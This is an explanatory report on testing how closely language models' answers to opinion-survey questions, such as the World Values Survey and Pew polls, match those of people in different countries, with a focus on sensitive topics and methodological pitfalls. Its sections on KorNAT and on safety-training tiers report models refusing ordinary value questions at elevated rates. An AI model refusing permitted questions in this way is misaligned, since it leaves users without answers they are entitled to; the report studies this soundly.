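# Sensitive social topics in tests of how well language models match human values across cultures

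## How surveys are used to test a model's values

Users ask language models questions on which people disagree, such as whether divorce is acceptable or how much religion should matter in a person's life. To find out whose answers a model's answers resemble, researchers give it questions from an opinion survey and compare its responses with the answers people gave the survey's interviewers. These human answers are the human reference, and an alignment score is any number that measures how close the model's responses are to them.

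The first large tests of this kind came in 2023. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs on 1,498 questions from Pew Research's American polls. On most topics, the models agreed with the American public about as much as Democrats and Republicans agree with each other on climate change. Another study that year, led by Esin Durmus, compared the model Claude with people in other countries. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) describes that study and compares models up to GPT-5 with surveys from 66 countries.

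Surveys are especially hard to use for testing a model's values on sensitive topics, which are topics that people in a given society find risky, private or divisive to discuss. A 2024 study of Egypt and the United States reported that models matched people's values less closely on these topics than on others. Easily overlooked details of the procedure affect whether that gap is real and how much of it comes from the models rather than the measurement.

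In this report, "a model's values" is shorthand for the pattern of answers that a test records. Santurkar and her co-authors state that they do not think language models have opinions of their own, only that models reflect the opinions of the people who had a part in making them. The tests do not require a stronger assumption.

### From a survey question to a model's answer

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each step, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software running it picks one. If the text is a survey question with lettered options followed by the word "Answer", most of the probability normally falls on the letters. A researcher with access to these probabilities can therefore see how the probability is divided among the options before a token is picked.

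Santurkar and colleagues took the probability the model gave each option letter, ignored every other token, and rescaled the numbers so that they added up to one. They left the refusal option out of that sum and computed its share separately. Suppose a model puts 0.30 on A, 0.18 on B, 0.09 on C, 0.03 on D and 0.15 on E, the refusal, with the remaining 0.25 spread over tokens that are not options. The four substantive answers total 0.60, so after rescaling A has 50 per cent, B 30, C 15 and D 5. These percentages are the model's response distribution, which a researcher can compare with the distribution of answers from human respondents. The refusal rate is 0.15 out of 0.75, the total for all five options, or 20 per cent.

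Researchers can also get a response distribution by asking the same question many times and counting the answers, or by having the model write down a percentage for each option. Liu and colleagues asked for percentages, on the grounds that next-token probabilities are often badly calibrated and not always available. A model may not produce the same distribution under each method, so readers of an alignment score need to know which one the researcher used.

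These probabilities come from training, which has several stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. That text contains many different views on divorce, and the model partly absorbs the mixture. Liu and colleagues call the result a statistical prior over human opinions. A model with only this training is called a base model, and it tends to continue a question instead of answering it. Instruction tuning corrects this by training the model on examples of instructions paired with suitable responses. Preference tuning then trains the model to favour responses preferred by human raters or by a reward model, a second model that imitates the raters' judgments. The later stages shift the prior towards the opinions in the preference data, which depend on who the raters were.

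Santurkar and colleagues scored language models against five American groups, from very conservative to very liberal, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. OpenAI's base model davinci scored between 0.77 and 0.79 with all five. Its text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had tuned on human feedback, scored lower with every group and much less evenly, at 0.72 with liberals and 0.66 with the very conservative. It also put more than 99 per cent of its probability on approval of Joe Biden. No large group of people is that unanimous, and this loss of variety is called narrowing. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tuning, because OpenAI published too little about how it had trained each model. Both models are also old.

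### The World Values Survey

The Pew polls that Santurkar and colleagues used cover only the United States. To compare countries, most researchers use the World Values Survey (WVS), an academic research programme that grew out of the European Values Study. Ronald Inglehart, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, started it with his team in 1981, and according to the WVS it has since worked in more than 120 societies. Its data are free for non-commercial use, which partly explains their popularity.

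The World Values Survey runs in waves, roughly one every five years. Wave 1, from 1981 to 1984, reached 13,586 people in 10 countries and societies, by the survey's own count. For Wave 7, which ran from 2017 to 2022, GESIS's *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset* lists 97,220 respondents in 66 countries and territories. A last update in April 2024 added interviews from India (2023) and Uzbekistan (2022), according to the European Values Study's *new dataset versions*. Wave 8 began in January 2024 and was scheduled to run until 2026. A test that uses Wave 7 as its human reference compares a model with people interviewed mostly between 2017 and 2022.

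The World Values Survey covers adults aged 18 or over who live in private households, whatever their citizenship. National teams draw representative samples. The target for Wave 7 was an effective sample of 1,200 people in countries with more than two million inhabitants and 1,000 in smaller ones. Most respondents answer face to face, usually at home. By December 2021, interviewers had recorded about half of the Wave 7 interviews on a computer and another third on paper, and nearly all the remaining answers came over the web or by post (World Values Survey, 2024). Each team translates an English master questionnaire into every language that at least 15 per cent of the country's people speak.

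The World Values Survey's Wave 7 questionnaire tells interviewers to read each question exactly as it stands and to explain that no answer is right or wrong. They do not read out "don't know", and record it only if the respondent volunteers it. Three items give an idea of the contents:

- How important is religion in your life? The respondent picks one of four options from "very important" to "not at all important".
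- Can most people be trusted, or do you need to be very careful in dealing with people? There are only these two options.
- Is divorce justifiable? The respondent picks a number from 1, "never justifiable", to 10, "always justifiable". The same scale serves for 18 other actions, among them cheating on taxes, abortion, homosexuality and a man beating his wife.

People in the same country can differ widely on such items. In the World Values Survey's 2017 data for the United States, 33 per cent of respondents called religion very important in their lives and 20 per cent called it not at all important.

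### Three kinds of question

Despite the instruction about right and wrong answers, the same questionnaire contains a short factual quiz. Interviewers ask which of France, China and India does not have a permanent seat on the United Nations Security Council. The answer is India even if most respondents choose China, so a model's answer should be judged by its accuracy rather than its agreement with respondents.

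The question "Do most Egyptians think divorce is acceptable?" is about values, but it is also a factual question about what people in a society believe, so a survey can check it. In 2018, interviewers put the divorce item, which uses a scale from 1 to 10, to 1,200 people in Egypt. The World Values Survey (2023) shows that 677 of them chose 1 to 5, 514 chose 6 to 10, and nine did not know. If "acceptable" means 6 or higher, 43 per cent of those who gave an answer found divorce acceptable, and the answer is no. But 231 people chose 5, which many of them may have taken for the middle of the scale, although a scale from 1 to 10 has no middle number. If they are counted as accepting divorce, the share rises to 63 per cent and the answer becomes yes. The corresponding shares for the United States in 2017 are 60 and 85 per cent (World Values Survey, 2024), a majority on either reading.

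The question about Egyptians has a checkable answer once someone sets a cut-off. If a test doesn't state the cut-off, a model's score depends partly on whether its answer fits the one the researcher had in mind. The figures are also raw counts of cases. The survey's catalogue warns against reading them as population estimates, which would require applying the survey's weights.

"Is divorce acceptable?" is a value question, meaning a question about what is good, acceptable or important, on which people can differ without anyone being mistaken about a fact. The 241 Egyptians who chose 1 and the 92 who chose 10 may know the same things about divorce. Some philosophers hold that moral questions still have correct answers, in which case at least one of these groups is wrong, but a survey cannot show which, however many people respond. The human reference is therefore not an answer key. If a model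 gives the same answer to a value question as most Egyptians, that shows only that it resembles them on that question. Its answer can be checked for accuracy if it is asked instead what most Egyptians think.

Some survey items can be read as questions about either facts or values. One WVS item asks whether people agree that when a mother works for pay, the children suffer. It is worded as a factual claim that one could check against studies of children. But the questionnaire lists it under social values, attitudes and stereotypes, and presumably many respondents answer it as a question about how mothers ought to live. A model that disagrees might be drawing on research findings or on a view about women's work, and its score would be the same either way. Other items make no sense for a model, such as how often its family has gone without enough food in the past year. Liu and colleagues removed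 questions that call for personal experience or have an objective answer, which left 144 questions of opinion.

### Three aims of a test

Even with a clean set of value questions, researchers may be after quite different things when they compute the same alignment score.

Researchers may want to describe a model's default values, meaning the answers it gives when the user hasn't mentioned any country or group. For this they use neutral framing, in which the prompt contains the question and its options but gives the model no identity. Comparing the model's answers with Egypt's response distribution then shows how close its defaults are to the answers Egyptians gave. A low score for Egypt is not necessarily a fault, because no single set of answers can match two societies that answer differently. Santurkar and colleagues give the example of Democrats and Republicans on abortion. They add that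 a close match with some groups would be undesirable, for instance if it meant reproducing racist views. They offer their measure as a probe and warn developers against optimising it indiscriminately. One can argue that a model sold in Egypt should by default answer more as Egyptians do, but that requires a separate argument about what the model is for.

A second aim is to test whether the model can answer as members of a group would. Researchers do this with persona framing, which asks the model to answer as a member of the group: "You are an adult living in Egypt. Is divorce justifiable?" Santurkar and colleagues tried assigning the identity through the answer to an earlier survey question, a short written self-description, or an instruction to pretend. Because the prompt names the group, its members' answers are a fair standard, and a poor match is a failure at the task. The model has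 to match the whole spread of those answers. If it always picks 5 when playing an Egyptian, it gives an answer that many Egyptians gave but misses the fifth of respondents who picked 1.

A researcher may instead want to know whether the model can predict a group's answers. With observer framing, the researcher asks the model, "How would an average Egyptian adult answer this question?" This turns a question about values into a factual question about a society, so the model's answer can be factually wrong. The wording still needs care, because "average" and "typical" can refer to different numbers. On divorce, the mean of the Egyptian answers is almost exactly 5, but the most common answer is 1. Asking for the percentage of Egyptians at each point on the scale avoids the ambiguity.

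Success at one of these tasks does not imply success at another. A model may predict Egyptians' answers well even though its default answers differ from theirs. In tests by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5 scored 0.83 against Chinese respondents when prompted in English without an identity and 0.90 when prompted in English to pretend to be from China. The first score measures its default answers and the second measures what it can do on request, so neither is GPT-5's true alignment with China.

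Published labels don't always make clear which aim a score serves. Liu and colleagues call their second condition persona steering, but they had the model answer as a single Chinese respondent and give a percentage for each option. One person would choose a single option, so giving a whole distribution is arguably closer to prediction. The wording of the prompt is therefore a better guide to what such a score measures than the name of the condition.

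## Evidence that agreement is lower on sensitive topics

The claim that models agree less with people on sensitive topics goes back to AlKhamissi, ElNokrashy and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*. They report in the abstract that misalignment grows for "culturally sensitive topics, such as those probing social values". The study mainly examines how the language of the prompt and the mix of languages in the training data affect a model's answers. The evidence on topics takes up one short section and an appendix, and is thinner than the abstract suggests.

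### The study of Egypt and the United States

AlKhamissi and colleagues picked 30 questions from Wave 7 of the World Values Survey that left room for cultural variation. From the survey's respondents they selected 303 pairs of one Egyptian and one American, matched on sex, age, social class, education level and marital status. They then used persona framing, with one prompt telling the model to answer as a married 46-year-old man from Fayoum, Egypt, who has a higher education and sees himself as lower middle class. Each answer was therefore compared with one respondent's reply rather than a national response distribution.

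The researchers tested four models, the largest of which was OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The other three each had 13 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training: mT0-XXL, trained on many languages; LLaMA-2-Chat, trained mainly on English; and AceGPT-Chat, a version of LLaMA-2-Chat trained further on Arabic and English text. Because the researchers did not have the interviewers' exact wording, they had ChatGPT write four versions of each question from a short description. They machine-translated these into Arabic, and native speakers corrected the translations. For every persona, each model answered each version five times, and the researchers used its most frequent answer.

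AlKhamissi and colleagues scored the models' answers in two ways: by the percentage of cases in which the model chose the same option as the respondent, and by a measure that also gives partial credit for a nearby option on an ordered scale. Averaged over the four models and both languages, the exact-match score was 27.0 for Egypt and 33.8 for the United States. With partial credit, the scores were 47.2 and 59.1, and every model scored higher for the United States. On exact matches, AceGPT-Chat scored slightly higher for Egypt, at 29.7 against 27.7.

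All of these scores are low. With partial credit, random guessing on a four-point ordered scale earns between 50 and 67 per cent on average, depending on the respondent's answer. This range is only a rough guide, because the 30 questions came in several formats and the models could also answer "don't know", but the study reports no chance level. The models' answers for Egypt were not clearly better than guesses.

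The researchers wanted to know whether a model could tell the two cultures apart, so they dropped every case in which the Egyptian and the American in a pair had given the same answer to a question. This made the difference between the countries look larger. In the remaining cases, a model that gives the same answer for both people can be right about at most one of them. Averaging the appendix's scores for the full set of answers, with partial credit, gives 50.7 for Egypt and 58.5 for the United States, which reduces the difference from about 12 points to about 8. The headline averages therefore don't measure the models' overall agreement with either population.

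The language of the prompt mattered less than the country. GPT-3.5 and AceGPT-Chat each gained about three points for Egypt when the researchers asked in Arabic, while LLaMA-2-Chat lost about three. AceGPT-Chat's extra Arabic training seems to have raised its score for Egypt but lowered its score for the United States. With Arabic prompts, it scored 49.5 for Egypt, compared with 44.7 for LLaMA-2-Chat. With English prompts, it scored 54.6 for the United States, compared with 63.9 for LLaMA-2-Chat.

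Agreement also varied among people within a country. On average, the models agreed more with respondents who were male, older, more educated or of a higher social class. But only seven of the 303 personas had a lower education, and only six were under 20.

To improve the match, AlKhamissi and colleagues devised a method they call anthropological prompting. The prompt begins with seven points from the methods of anthropology, such as the difference between an insider's and an outsider's view of a culture, and the influence of income and personal experience on people's answers. The model then writes a paragraph of reasoning as someone in the persona's situation before it chooses an option. With GPT-3.5 and English prompts, this raised the score for Egypt from 48.3 to 51.0 with partial credit and from 24.4 to 28.4 for exact matches, and it made the scores more even across social classes. The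 ordinary prompt told the model to give only a number, so some of the gain may come simply from letting it reason. The researchers reported the gain by demographic group but not by topic, so it is unclear whether the method helps on sensitive questions in particular.

### What the results by theme can support

The World Values Survey sorts its questions into themes, and the 30 questions cover seven of them:

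| Theme | Questions |
|---|---|
| Social capital, trust and membership of organisations | 8 |
| Political interest and participation | 6 |
| Social values, attitudes and stereotypes | 4 |
| Security | 4 |
| Political culture and regimes | 3 |
| Migration | 3 |
| Religious values | 2 |

AlKhamissi and colleagues present the theme scores only as charts, without the numbers. They discuss GPT-3.5's results in the body of the paper and put the other models' charts in an appendix. Their commentary is about the effect of the prompt's language. Arabic prompts brought GPT-3.5 closer to Egyptians on social values, political interest and security. For the American survey, the language made little difference except on migration, where English did slightly better. They do not state how far social values fell below the other themes, or test whether the difference could be due to chance.

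They do not define a sensitive topic either. They initially hypothesised that misalignment would increase for "uncommon cultural topics", but uncommon topics are not the same as sensitive ones, since people may constantly discuss a topic that divides them. The four questions under social values cover the importance of friends, neighbours of a different race, neighbours who are immigrants, and whether society needs revolution, gradual reform or defence against subversion. Race and immigration are sensitive topics in many places, but the importance of friends is not. The theme is supposed to show the effect of sensitivity, yet it omits the questions on divorce, abortion and homosexuality, which the same survey covers at length and which are the most likely to show that effect.

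ChatGPT's rewording also changed the meaning of some of the four questions. The survey asks people which groups they would not like to have as neighbours, and interviewers record each group as mentioned or not mentioned. One of ChatGPT's versions asks whether the presence of neighbours of a different race is "not mentioned in your neighborhood". Another asks how important it is to have immigrants as neighbours. Respondents answered neither of these questions, so a poor match on them is weak evidence about anyone's values.

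Question format can also cause the same model to score differently on two themes, regardless of how sensitive they are. The eight questions on trust and organisations are mostly scales of confidence, so under partial credit a model that is one step off still gets most of the credit, which is impossible on a question with only two answers. Exact matching favours questions with fewer options, because a guess is more likely to be right. Each theme also has only two to eight questions, so one badly worded item can noticeably change the theme's score.

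Even a clear result would only have compared themes within one values survey. Attending religious services is a behaviour, and confidence in the World Bank may depend on what a person knows about it, but none of the 30 questions has an answer that one could look up. So the study can't show whether models handle facts about a society better than its values.

### The same models on facts and values

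Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *KorNAT*, tested seven models on value questions and knowledge questions for South Korea. GPT-3.5 drafted 4,000 value questions on current issues, using keywords from reports on social conflict and from a year of news articles, and people revised them twice. For comparison, 6,174 Koreans answered the value questions on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with an average of 219 answers per question. Another 6,000 questions tested knowledge from Korean school textbooks, each with four options and one correct answer.

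A model's score on a value question is the share of Koreans who chose the same option, and its score on the factual questions is the share it got right. All seven models scored lower on values, but the two scores have different limits. The highest possible score on values, called the agreement ceiling, is only 0.450 because Koreans disagree with one another. A model would reach it by always picking the most popular option. Random guessing would score 0.20 on values and 0.25 on facts. The last two columns of the table therefore show how far each model got from guessing (0 per cent) towards the best possible score (100 per cent), calculated from the scores that Lee and colleagues published.

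| Model | Score on values | Accuracy on facts | Values, from guessing to best | Facts, from guessing to best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.252 | 0.322 | 21% | 10% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.290 | 0.320 | 36% | 9% |
| GPT-4 | 0.260 | 0.386 | 24% | 18% |
| Claude-1 | 0.286 | 0.335 | 34% | 11% |
| HyperCLOVA X | 0.253 | 0.707 | 21% | 61% |
| PaLM-2 | 0.331 | 0.664 | 52% | 55% |
| Gemini Pro | 0.303 | 0.639 | 41% | 52% |

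With that correction, the pattern no longer holds for every model. Four of the models did better on values than on facts, although for GPT-4 the difference is smaller than the variation between prompts. PaLM-2 did about equally well on both. The expected gap in favor of facts is large only for HyperCLOVA X, which the Korean company Naver trained extensively on Korean text. It scored far higher than the American models on Korean history and literature, but its answers to the value questions were among the furthest from those of Koreans.

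Much of HyperCLOVA X's shortfall seems to come from its tendency not to take a side. Lee and colleagues also computed a score that treats "neutral" as the right answer wherever neither agreement nor disagreement has a majority, and HyperCLOVA X was the only model to beat a strategy of always answering "neutral". When they asked it how someone from Korea would respond, its ordinary score rose from 0.253 to 0.332, which is 53 per cent of the way from guessing to the ceiling. Asking how an American would respond raised it almost as much, to 0.319. The gain therefore came more from getting the model to take a side than from any special knowledge of Koreans that the prompt brought out.

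Both the factual and the value questions have weaknesses that affect the comparison. The factual questions include mathematics and science, which are not about Korea. GPT-4 got only 47 per cent of the school-level English questions right, which is so low for that model that the test's format probably lowered its score. If so, the factual scores understate some models' factual knowledge, and the apparent advantage on values is partly an artefact. The value questions cover public issues generally, and Lee and colleagues did not rate how sensitive each one was. There is some evidence that the value score reflects differences people notice. When Koreans compared explained answers from PaLM-2 and Llama-2 to 100 of these questions, most preferred PaLM-2's on 94 of them.

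Refusal rates differed more clearly between the two kinds of question. On average, the models declined 3.91 per cent of the value questions and 0.06 per cent of the factual ones. GPT-4 declined about 14 per cent of the value questions and Claude-1 about 12 per cent, while four of the models declined none. Because Lee and colleagues excluded refusals, the alignment scores for GPT-4 and Claude-1 cover only the questions they answered.

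*North or South?* (2026) gives newer models a similar pair of tests, with 708 knowledge questions and 675 questions on society and culture, for which the expected answer depends on whether one takes a South or a North Korean point of view. Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average accuracy on the social questions. The models as a group matched the South Korean answer more often than the North Korean one, by about 5 percentage points with a plain instruction and about 12 when they had to adopt a persona. This shows that better models still match one society more closely than another on the same questions. The results do not separate facts from values, though, because many of the knowledge questions require calculations in several steps. A difference in accuracy between the two sets would therefore reflect the difficulty of the calculations as well as the sensitivity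 of the topics.

In *Bias Ahead*, Voria, De Lucia and colleagues (2026) gave 500 sensitive prompts to three small open models, including Llama 3.1 8B, and judged the responses by hand. The responses were often factually correct but did not acknowledge the ethical or personal side of the question. This fits the idea that knowing about a topic and handling it well are separate abilities. However, the researchers relied on their own judgments instead of surveying a population, and they included no harmless prompts for comparison.

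### Newer results by topic

Several later studies looked at which way models lean on particular topics. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) tested ten models in 11 languages on 63 questions from the World Values Survey and the Hofstede Values Survey Module, both designed for comparing countries. It collected 332,640 responses, some to prompts that named a culture whose perspective the model should take and some to prompts that did not. The models gave fairly neutral answers on most topics and progressive ones on a few, such as social tolerance, regardless of which country their developers came from. Their answers were systematically closer to the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan than to those of the other countries. Naming a culture shifted the answers more than changing the language did, but neither removed the lean toward those four countries' values.

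Whether a test finds that models do worse on tolerance than on other topics depends on which countries the researchers chose. A neutral answer lies in the middle of the scale, so it is never very far from any country's average. A progressive answer on tolerance lies near one end, close to the Dutch average but far from the average in a country where most people reject the behaviour in question.

A test of more recent models by *The Economist* points the same way. In the summer of 2026, the magazine put questions from the World Values Survey to 25 models and placed the results on a map that researchers use to compare countries. One axis runs from an emphasis on economic and physical security to an emphasis on tolerance, trust and self-expression, and the other runs from traditional to secular values. According to Il Post's *I chatbot sono moderatamente progressisti* (2026), all but one of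 the models landed in the self-expression half of the map. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Flash were further toward self-expression than Sweden, the country furthest in that direction.

The exception was Talkie, a model trained only on text from before 1931. *More biases of AI models* (2026), a post on the blog Why Evolution Is True, quotes extracts from the magazine's article. In these, Talkie's answers rate God as extremely important, describe it as "very proud to be a citizen of Great Britain" and show stronger support for law and order than those of any frontier model. Even so, Il Post reports that Talkie's answers were less traditional than those of people in Latin American or African countries, and that none of the models reflected the values of those regions. In the blogger's reading, the chart also places Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI, well towards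 the traditional end on religion, which Il Post's account does not mention.

The map shows which way a model leans, but it is poorly suited to comparing topics because each position combines answers to several questions, some about abortion or religion and others about milder matters such as trust in other people. These questions also separate people especially well, which makes differences look larger. A model that is far from Egypt on the map might still give answers close to Egypt's on most of the survey.

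Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) report scores by topic in *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys*. They drew 100 people at random from the World Values Survey and had GPT-4o-mini, Qwen 3 and Llama 4 answer 16 questions on gender, politics and religion as each person. Accuracy was only slightly better than guessing on all three topics. It was often lowest on religion, with scores such as 31 and 34 per cent, while most scores on gender were between 36 and 42 per cent.

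Yu and colleagues also measured how far each model's answers as a group would have to move along the scale to match the distribution of people's answers. The ranking of topics by this distance varied between models. When asked directly, GPT-4o-mini was furthest off on religion, with a distance of 0.70, compared with 0.56 on gender, and Qwen 3 showed the same order. Llama 4 was closest on religion, at 0.53, and furthest off on gender, at 0.83.

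In one example from Yu and colleagues, a man born in the 1970s had agreed that a university education is more important for a boy than for a girl. Answering as him, the model strongly disagreed and gave the reason that he valued education equally for both. For half of the questions, the models' arguments supported a single view whatever the person's background. But the researchers chose gender, politics and religion because opinions on them are strongest, and they included no non-sensitive topic for comparison. Their figures therefore show that these three topics are hard for the models, but not whether sensitive topics are harder than others.

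*Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) directly tests whether models track disagreement between countries. For each of 19 moral topics, it compares how much the average judgment varied across 55 countries in the World Values Survey with how much a model's judgments varied when those countries were named. The two would be positively correlated if a model had learned which topics countries disagree on, but for all five models the correlation was negative (-0.04 to -0.20) and not statistically significant. The models' judgments also varied far less across countries, with an average variance of at most 0.021, compared with 0.075 in the survey. A model that treats all countries nearly alike will make larger errors on the topics where countries differ most.

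That result should carry little weight today. The models, which included versions of GPT-2, had between 125 and 774 million parameters, a tiny fraction of what current systems have. The human averages are also wrong, because the researchers counted "don't know" and missing answers as 0 on a scale that starts at 1. The more people in a country who declined to say whether something was justifiable, the less accepting that country appears. Sensitive questions often go unanswered, so the error is likely to be largest on those topics.

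### How well supported the claim is

There is only weak evidence that language models generally match human values less well on sensitive topics. The study that introduced this claim did not define sensitivity, tested few questions that were clearly sensitive, and published no figures for the difference. Where researchers have tested the same models on both facts and values, the result depends on the model and on whether the analysis accounts for disagreement among the people surveyed.

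The evidence is stronger for a narrower claim, that most models tested in 2025 and 2026 answered questions about religion and social tolerance more like people in secular, permissive societies than like people in the rest of the world. That should lower agreement on these topics in a country like Egypt and could raise it in a country like Sweden. It would also explain why the general claim seemed plausible to researchers who started with Egypt.

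To show that agreement is generally lower on sensitive topics, researchers would have to rate questions for sensitivity before testing, include harmless questions in the same format, and compare the scores within each country. A test in the Middle East and North Africa grouped its questions into sensitivity tiers, but its results are hard to interpret without considering the refusals, which a later section covers.

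## Choosing questions and rating how sensitive they are

To compare sensitive questions with harmless ones, a researcher has to sort them before any model answers. If the sorting comes afterwards, questions on which models did badly will tend to look sensitive, and models will then score badly on the sensitive group because of how it was chosen. Sorting also requires a definition of "sensitive", and researchers use at least five, which pick out different questions.

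### Five definitions

Survey methodologists usually call a question sensitive if people are reluctant to answer it. At a workshop of the US National Academies, the survey researcher Ting Yan gave three reasons for this: people find the question intrusive, they fear what might happen if their answer became known, or they want to give the answer that society approves of. Slides published by the National Academies give income, marijuana use and voting as the respective examples. More people skip sensitive questions, according to Duke University's *Tipsheet* (2020), and some abandon the survey. But many of the standard examples are useless for testing a model because they concern the respondent's own life. On value questions, people can also protect themselves by giving a safe answer instead of none. Only nine of the 1,200 Egyptians in the World Values Survey failed to place divorce on the scale,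 so divorce would not be classified as sensitive in Egypt if the rating were based on missing answers.

Sensitivity can also be defined as disagreement within a country. *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?* (Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour, 2025) used findings from the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of voters, to choose in advance some topics on which American men and women would differ and others on which they would not. The divisive topics were abortion, illegal immigration, LGBTQ issues and claims about Black Americans, and the less divisive ones included sports and entertainment. This method relies on evidence about people rather than a researcher's intuition. But disagreement lowers the agreement ceiling, so scores on divisive questions will tend to be lower for that reason alone.

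Researchers who study culture often look for differences between countries. These differences show how countries compare, so they cannot show whether a question is sensitive within a single country, such as Egypt.

Human annotators can rate each question by reading it. They may notice things that no survey statistic shows, such as wording that is ordinary in one country and offensive in another. Their ratings depend on who they are and what they are told to look for.

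The last definition counts a topic as sensitive if safety training, which teaches a model to avoid harmful responses, has probably made the model cautious about it. This makes sense for a study of refusals, but a high refusal rate on these questions partly confirms the researchers' guess about the training and does not show that anyone in Egypt finds the topic risky to discuss.

### One question in seven countries

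The acceptability of homosexuality shows how far these definitions can differ. In the Pew Research Center report *In 25-Country Survey, Americans Especially Likely To View Fellow Citizens as Morally Bad*, Evans, Lesage and colleagues (2026) analysed surveys from 2025 in which people rated each of nine behaviours as morally unacceptable, morally acceptable or not a moral issue. MambaOnline's *Almost Half of South Africans Believe Homosexuality Is Morally Wrong* gives Pew's figures for South Africa and Türkiye.

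The table also contains a simple measure of disagreement, the chance that two randomly chosen people fall on different sides. If a share *p* call homosexuality wrong, this chance is 2*p*(1 − *p*). The calculation groups everyone else together, including those who gave no answer.

| Country | Call homosexuality morally wrong | Chance that two people differ |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 96% | 8% |
| Indonesia | 93% | 13% |
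| Türkiye | 80% | 32% |
| South Africa | 49% | 50% |
| United States | 39% | 48% |
| Germany | 5% | 10% |
| Sweden | 5% | 10% |

The question is highly sensitive in South Africa and the United States, and hardly sensitive in Nigeria or Sweden, if sensitivity is measured by disagreement within each country. Measuring it by differences between countries gives all seven the same rating, which is close to the highest possible. A rating based on safety training would also be the same everywhere, as long as the developer sells the same model in every country.

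The table doesn't show how reluctant people are to answer. Most Nigerians can presumably condemn homosexuality to an interviewer without risk, while the few who accept it have good reason to keep quiet. In Sweden, the few who condemn it are the ones with a reason to hesitate. A question can therefore look easy to answer in both countries and still be risky for a minority in each.

Ratings do not transfer well in the other direction either. American annotators might well rate gambling as a harmless topic, since only 29 per cent of Americans call it morally wrong, compared with 89 per cent of people in Indonesia. Ratings also go out of date as attitudes change. Evans and colleagues report that the share of Kenyans who call divorce wrong fell from 59 per cent in 2013 to 30 per cent in 2025, while the share in India rose from 53 to 65 per cent.

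### Tiers based on safety training

The most elaborate attempt to sort survey questions by sensitivity comes from a study of the Middle East and North Africa. Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026), in *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, tested 26 models, including Llama 3.1, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5. They took 864 questions from Wave 7 of the World Values Survey and from the Arab Opinion Index, a survey of Arab countries, and divided them into three sensitivity tiers:

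- 47 benign questions, about demographics and preferences, such as the importance of family.
- 788 moderate questions, which involve values but which safety training does not directly target.
- 29 sensitive questions, on topics that Western developers commonly target in safety training, such as homosexuality, domestic violence, gender equality and religious tolerance.

Zahraei and colleagues say the tiers reflect expected sensitivity to safety training, not how sensitive the topics are in themselves, so the sensitive tier includes questions on which a society is almost unanimous. In Libya, the average answer on whether homosexuality is justifiable was 1.1 on a scale from 1 to 10, so nearly everyone must have chosen 1.

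The lead author assigned the questions to tiers, and two co-authors reviewed the assignments. As a check, three annotators who had not seen the assignments sorted a sample of 100 questions. The sample was proportional to the size of the tiers, so it had five benign questions, 92 moderate ones and only three sensitive ones. Two annotators labelled all three as sensitive. The third disagreed about one, a question about whether the respondent would support a Sunni as president or prime minister.

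Three questions are too few to validate a tier of 29. An annotator who agreed with the researchers half the time would still match them on all three one time in eight. Zahraei and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that this is a weak check, but in the main text they call the identification of sensitive questions reliable.

Across the whole sample, pairs of annotators agreed on 90 to 93 per cent of the questions, but Fleiss' kappa was only 0.40. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It was low because so many questions were rated moderate that annotators assigning tiers at random, in the same proportions as the sample, would agree about 85 per cent of the time. Agreement of 91 per cent is six points above that, out of a possible 15, which gives a kappa of 0.40.

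The annotators had the most trouble with the benign tier. For each of its five sampled questions, at least one annotator disagreed with the benign label, and they tended to rate items such as "Do you believe in hell?" as moderate. Zahraei and colleagues argue that this does not affect their findings, which depend on the contrast between sensitive questions and the rest. But they calculate excess refusal by subtracting the refusal rate on benign questions from the rate on sensitive ones. If some of the benign questions are really moderate, the baseline may be too high, and the study would understate the excess.

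The researchers also wanted a tier that did not depend on their own judgement. They had three models, GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-3-12B-IT, rate all 864 questions from 0 to 3 without telling them which questions other models had refused. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.673. Alpha is one minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so the models disagreed about a third as much as random ratings would. The ordinal version used here counts a 0 against a 3 as a bigger disagreement than a 2 against a 3. By a common rule of thumb, 0.667 is the minimum for tentative conclusions and 0.8 for firm ones.

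The 222 questions with an average rating of at least 2 formed a wider tier, which included all 29 of the original sensitive questions. That supports the researchers' choice of those 29, but they left out 193 others that the models rated as similarly sensitive. The choice matters because one of the study's main results about refusals appeared in the average scores for the narrow tier but not in those for the wider one.

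Ratings by models are not a good substitute for ratings by people from the region. The three models may agree because they learned from similar text. All three are also among the 26 models that the study tested, though the paper mentions this overlap for only two. Their ratings were still useful for identifying 71 questions that they rated low on sensitivity but that the tested models often failed to answer, apparently because the tested models lacked the ability. A researcher who defined sensitive questions as the ones models refuse would have counted these as sensitive too.

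With only 29 questions, the narrow tier also supports few conclusions about particular topics. Eight questions concern gender equality and six concern religious tolerance, so these two topics make up almost half of the tier's average. Only three concern LGBTQ people. If the researchers favoured questions on which they expected refusals, this would bias every comparison between tiers.

### Hand-picked statements and public ratings

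Researchers can also collect material on topics they already consider sensitive, instead of sorting an existing questionnaire. *CIVICS* (Pistilli, Leidinger and colleagues, 2024) contains 699 statements on LGBTQI rights, social welfare, immigration, disability rights and surrogacy. Native or near-native speakers picked them by hand from German, Italian, French, English and Turkish documents by governments, civil rights groups and news agencies. The statements therefore use the terms of local debates, which a translated American questionnaire often does not.

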